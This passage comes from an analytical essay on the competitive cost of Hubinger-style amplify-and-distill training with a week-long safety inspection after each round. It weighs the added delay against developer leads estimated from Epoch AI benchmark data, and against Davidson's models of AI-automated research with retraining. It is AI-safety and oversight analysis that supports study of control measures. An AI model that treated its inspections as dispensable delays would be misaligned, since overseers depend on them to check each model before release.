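On the smaller cluster, with a fixed time of one hour per round, total work determines how long training takes. Ten rounds take only nine hours longer than the single stage, in a run of seven weeks. But if the amplifier needed twice as many model calls, generating the answers would take another 11 days. This developer should try to save compute and needn't worry about the number of rounds.

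On the larger cluster, the work takes about half a day, so the one-week check in each round accounts for nearly all of the 70.5 days. Doubling the number of model calls would add less than three hours, but removing one round would save a week. This developer should merge rounds wherever that doesn't make the checks less reliable.

As in the earlier comparison of ten rounds with one run, the added time is the same on both clusters, at nine hours for an hour per round or 63 days for a week-long check. The week-long check is decisive on the smaller cluster too, where it more than doubles the total time. An hour per round makes training on the larger cluster take 1.7 times as long, but hardly any developer would lose a race by nine hours.

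The comparison may assume an unrealistically fast single stage. If that stage consists of 1,000 reinforcement learning updates on day-long tasks, it takes at least 125 days, even when updates can use data up to 7 updates old. Ten rounds with day-long amplified answers and week-long checks would take at least 80 days, which is faster because the developer waits for a day-long answer only ten times. With half-hour tasks, the minimum for reinforcement learning drops to 2.6 days, and the rounds with checks are far slower.

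Hubinger expects reinforcement learning in complex environments to be much less competitive than simple language modeling, because collecting fresh data is difficult and the model learns little from each example. But he argues that language modeling's advantage doesn't matter if it can't produce a powerful system on its own. Similarly, a fast training stage is a serious alternative to ten rounds only if it produces a comparable model.

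### Is the delay shorter than the lead?

The ten rounds are training-competitive only if the added nine hours or 63 days are shorter than the developer's lead. That lead is harder to establish.

One possible measure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. In 2026, Epoch AI found that the top-scoring model had changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model held the top place for about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had held it for 352 days.

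A developer with a seven-week lead can run ten rounds and stay competitive if the fixed time per round is at most a little over five days. The rival also goes through one stage, so only nine of the ten rounds add delay. An hour per round is well within this limit, but a week per round exceeds it.

But the time a model spends at the top is an imperfect measure of its developer's lead, because a better model from the same developer also ends it. According to the scores and release dates in a later Epoch AI table, 17 models set a record after GPT-4, and 8 of them were OpenAI models that replaced another OpenAI model. OpenAI held the top place for all but about six weeks between September 2024 and June 2026. Counted by developer instead of by model, the median stay at the top was about eleven weeks.

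Small differences in score also count as a change at the top. GPT-5 Pro displaced GPT-5 with a score only 0.3 points higher. The earlier page ranks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro just above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the later table reverses the order. Epoch AI warns that it periodically recalculates old scores, and that several stays at the top would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

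A single model's score is too uncertain to establish a lead of a few weeks. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals roughly 26 days of progress. The 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, or about five and a half months of progress.

A developer can also lead in one field and trail in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1, but was three points behind it on software engineering. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra was tied for first with Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so neither developer had a measurable overall lead. The index also dates models by their release. A developer may have a better model internally months earlier, so a rival looking only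 at public scores would underestimate its lead.

Comparing when different groups of developers reach the same score measures the lag more directly. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI also puts this gap at 8 points. At 14 points a year, that would take nearly seven months to close, so converting points into time gives only a rough estimate. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

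The next table shows how much fixed time each round could have, in whole days, before nine extra rounds used up the lead.

| Measure of the lead | Length | Longest fixed time per round |
|---|---|---|
| Median time a model stays at the top | 7 weeks | 5 days |
| Median time a developer stays at the top | 11 weeks | 8 days |
| Closed models over open-weight models | 4 months | 13 days |
| American models over Chinese models | 7 months | 23 days |

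A week-long check is too slow only by the first measure. However, the last two rows compare groups, so a single developer can't count on having that much time. Those rows apply if the leading developers all adopt the same checks, because the relevant lead is then their joint lead over everyone else. Hubinger's definition allows for such a group. A cautious group would plan for the smallest gap between American and Chinese models, four months, rather than the average.

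### Can a developer make up for lost time?

If each inspected model depends on the one before, ten one-week inspections take at least ten weeks, no matter how much the developer spends. The developer may then abandon the method, or keep the rounds and shorten the inspections, which take up most of the time. Either choice would give up some of the safety the method was meant to provide. A method that developers drop under pressure would not meet Hubinger's standard that a proposal should substantially reduce the overall risk from AI.

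Still, a developer may be able to save time elsewhere by using more GPUs to shorten pretraining, which has a serial floor of only hours. Pretraining runs have also become longer, so there is more time to save. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than 8.6 months (90% confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2 months) are not worthwhile, because a developer that started later could use better hardware and algorithms.

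If a pretraining run would take 8.6 months, finishing it 63 days sooner requires about 1.3 times as many GPUs, provided the work divides evenly. The total GPU time stays the same because the larger cluster runs for fewer days. The 63 days saved would make room for nine extra week-long checks without changing the release date. But a rival with as many GPUs could speed up its own pretraining too, and would finish first if it had no checks to wait for.

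The developer can continue some other work during the inspections. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) describe the final run as the last step in a long process that includes running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data and training unreleased models. Much of this work doesn't depend on the model under inspection. The developer can use its GPUs for experiments or for pretraining the next model, so it loses calendar time but doesn't have to leave them idle.

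The delay also doesn't have to make releases less frequent. If each model took nine weeks longer to finish, a developer that trains several generations in parallel could still release one every two months, though each release would come nine weeks later. This requires enough GPUs and inspectors to work on several models at once, and it works only if each model can be started before the previous one is finished.

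A better model could also compensate for a late release. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by 2.4 points in 63 days. If ten rounds produced a model 2.4 points better than a single stage would have, the developer would be about as competitive on its release date as it would have been with the faster method. No such gain has been measured for any of the rounds described in the previous section. Progress may also have sped up, in which case a delay would put the developer further behind. In the November edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

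The delay can also be expressed in compute. In its estimate of the longest worthwhile run, Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation for the same money. At those combined rates, a rival that starts its run 63 days later can get roughly 27% more out of the same budget. A developer with much more money than its rivals may find that loss acceptable.

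### Rivals have rounds too

The 63-day figure compares ten rounds with a single stage. But Meta ran six rounds of post-training for Llama 3, and NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in six sequential stages. If a rival runs six stages, each with the same one-week check, ten rounds take four weeks longer instead of nine, which is less than even a seven-week lead.

This comparison depends more on the checks than on the number of rounds. Suppose the rival runs six stages with an hour of automated tests each, then spends a week inspecting only the finished model. Ten rounds with a week-long inspection after each would take almost nine weeks longer, nearly the same gap as against a single-stage rival. A developer bears the whole delay if it alone inspects every model. If its rivals accept similar inspections, by agreement or by law, most of its delay relative to them disappears.

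Rivals may also have to adopt amplify-and-distill. Developers currently improve their training data partly by paying experts for demonstrations and copying tasks from software that people have written. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, argues that these sources will run out once models are better than the best people. The models would then have to spend a lot of time and scarce compute thinking in order to write better demonstrations than any they learned from. Forethought calls this the core idea of iterated distillation and amplification.

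If that is right, the time needed to generate amplified answers would slow all the leading developers, not just the most cautious. But the effect may be small. Training data has already come close to the level of human experts in many areas, and Forethought considers it plausible that software progress in those areas hasn't slowed.

### When each model helps to build the next

So far the delay has applied to each model separately. Delays would accumulate if each model did the research for its successor, because one late model would make all the later ones late. Tom Davidson modeled such a process in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He assumes that AI systems have taken over all AI research and that their improvements to AI software keep accelerating progress. He then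 asks how much the need to train new models would slow this progress.

Davidson's best guess is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the pace doubles only if training also takes half as long. This requires a sixth doubling, which the developer uses to train an equally capable model with half the compute instead of a better model with the same compute. With six doublings instead of five, progress takes about 20% longer to accelerate. The slowdown is much larger in fast scenarios. If one doubling were enough without retraining, retraining would raise the number to two.

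Davidson's spreadsheet models give larger delays. They start with AI that can do all AI research, at a time when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The first training run takes 100 days in one version and 30 days in another. The table shows the time until capabilities become infinite in the model. Davidson points out that in reality progress would reach some other limit first.

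| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the process take about twice as long with a 30-day first run and about three times as long with a 100-day one. These delays are longer than the simple calculation's 20% because that calculation assumes developers gradually shorten their runs as software progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when AI takes over the research. The spreadsheets assume that AI takes over suddenly, while training still takes 30 or 100 days. Which estimate is closer depends on how much warning developers have.

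Some of the slowdown in the spreadsheets comes from research having less compute, because retraining takes half the compute that would otherwise all go to research. A developer could reduce this effect by buying more machines, but the spreadsheets combine it with the effect of longer training. They also assume that training accumulates from one model to the next, much like a warm start, so training each new model from scratch could take longer.

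The 20% figure also assumes, as Davidson notes, that developers can parallelize training enough to halve its duration whenever they halve the compute. If they can't, he writes, retraining could slow progress much more. The assumption is reasonable for today's pretraining runs, which are far enough from their serial floor, but less reasonable for rounds with inspections.

Suppose training a new model takes 100 days, including 30 for inspections that always take the same time. If the rest of the work takes half as long for each new model as for the last, the next three models take 65, 47.5 and 38.75 days, and no model takes less than 30. In Davidson's simple calculation, those three would take 50, 25 and 12.5 days.

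The same problem limits Forethought's later argument about training data. Its central claim is that progress can still accelerate if every step takes, say, 50% longer, because the proportional slowdown is the same at each step. But a fixed inspection time slows later steps proportionally more, because it takes up a larger share of the total time as everything else gets faster.

Better AI might shorten the inspections too, since the inspector in Hubinger's proposal improves with each round. The time saved would depend on how much of the evidence a person still has to read and understand before approving the model.
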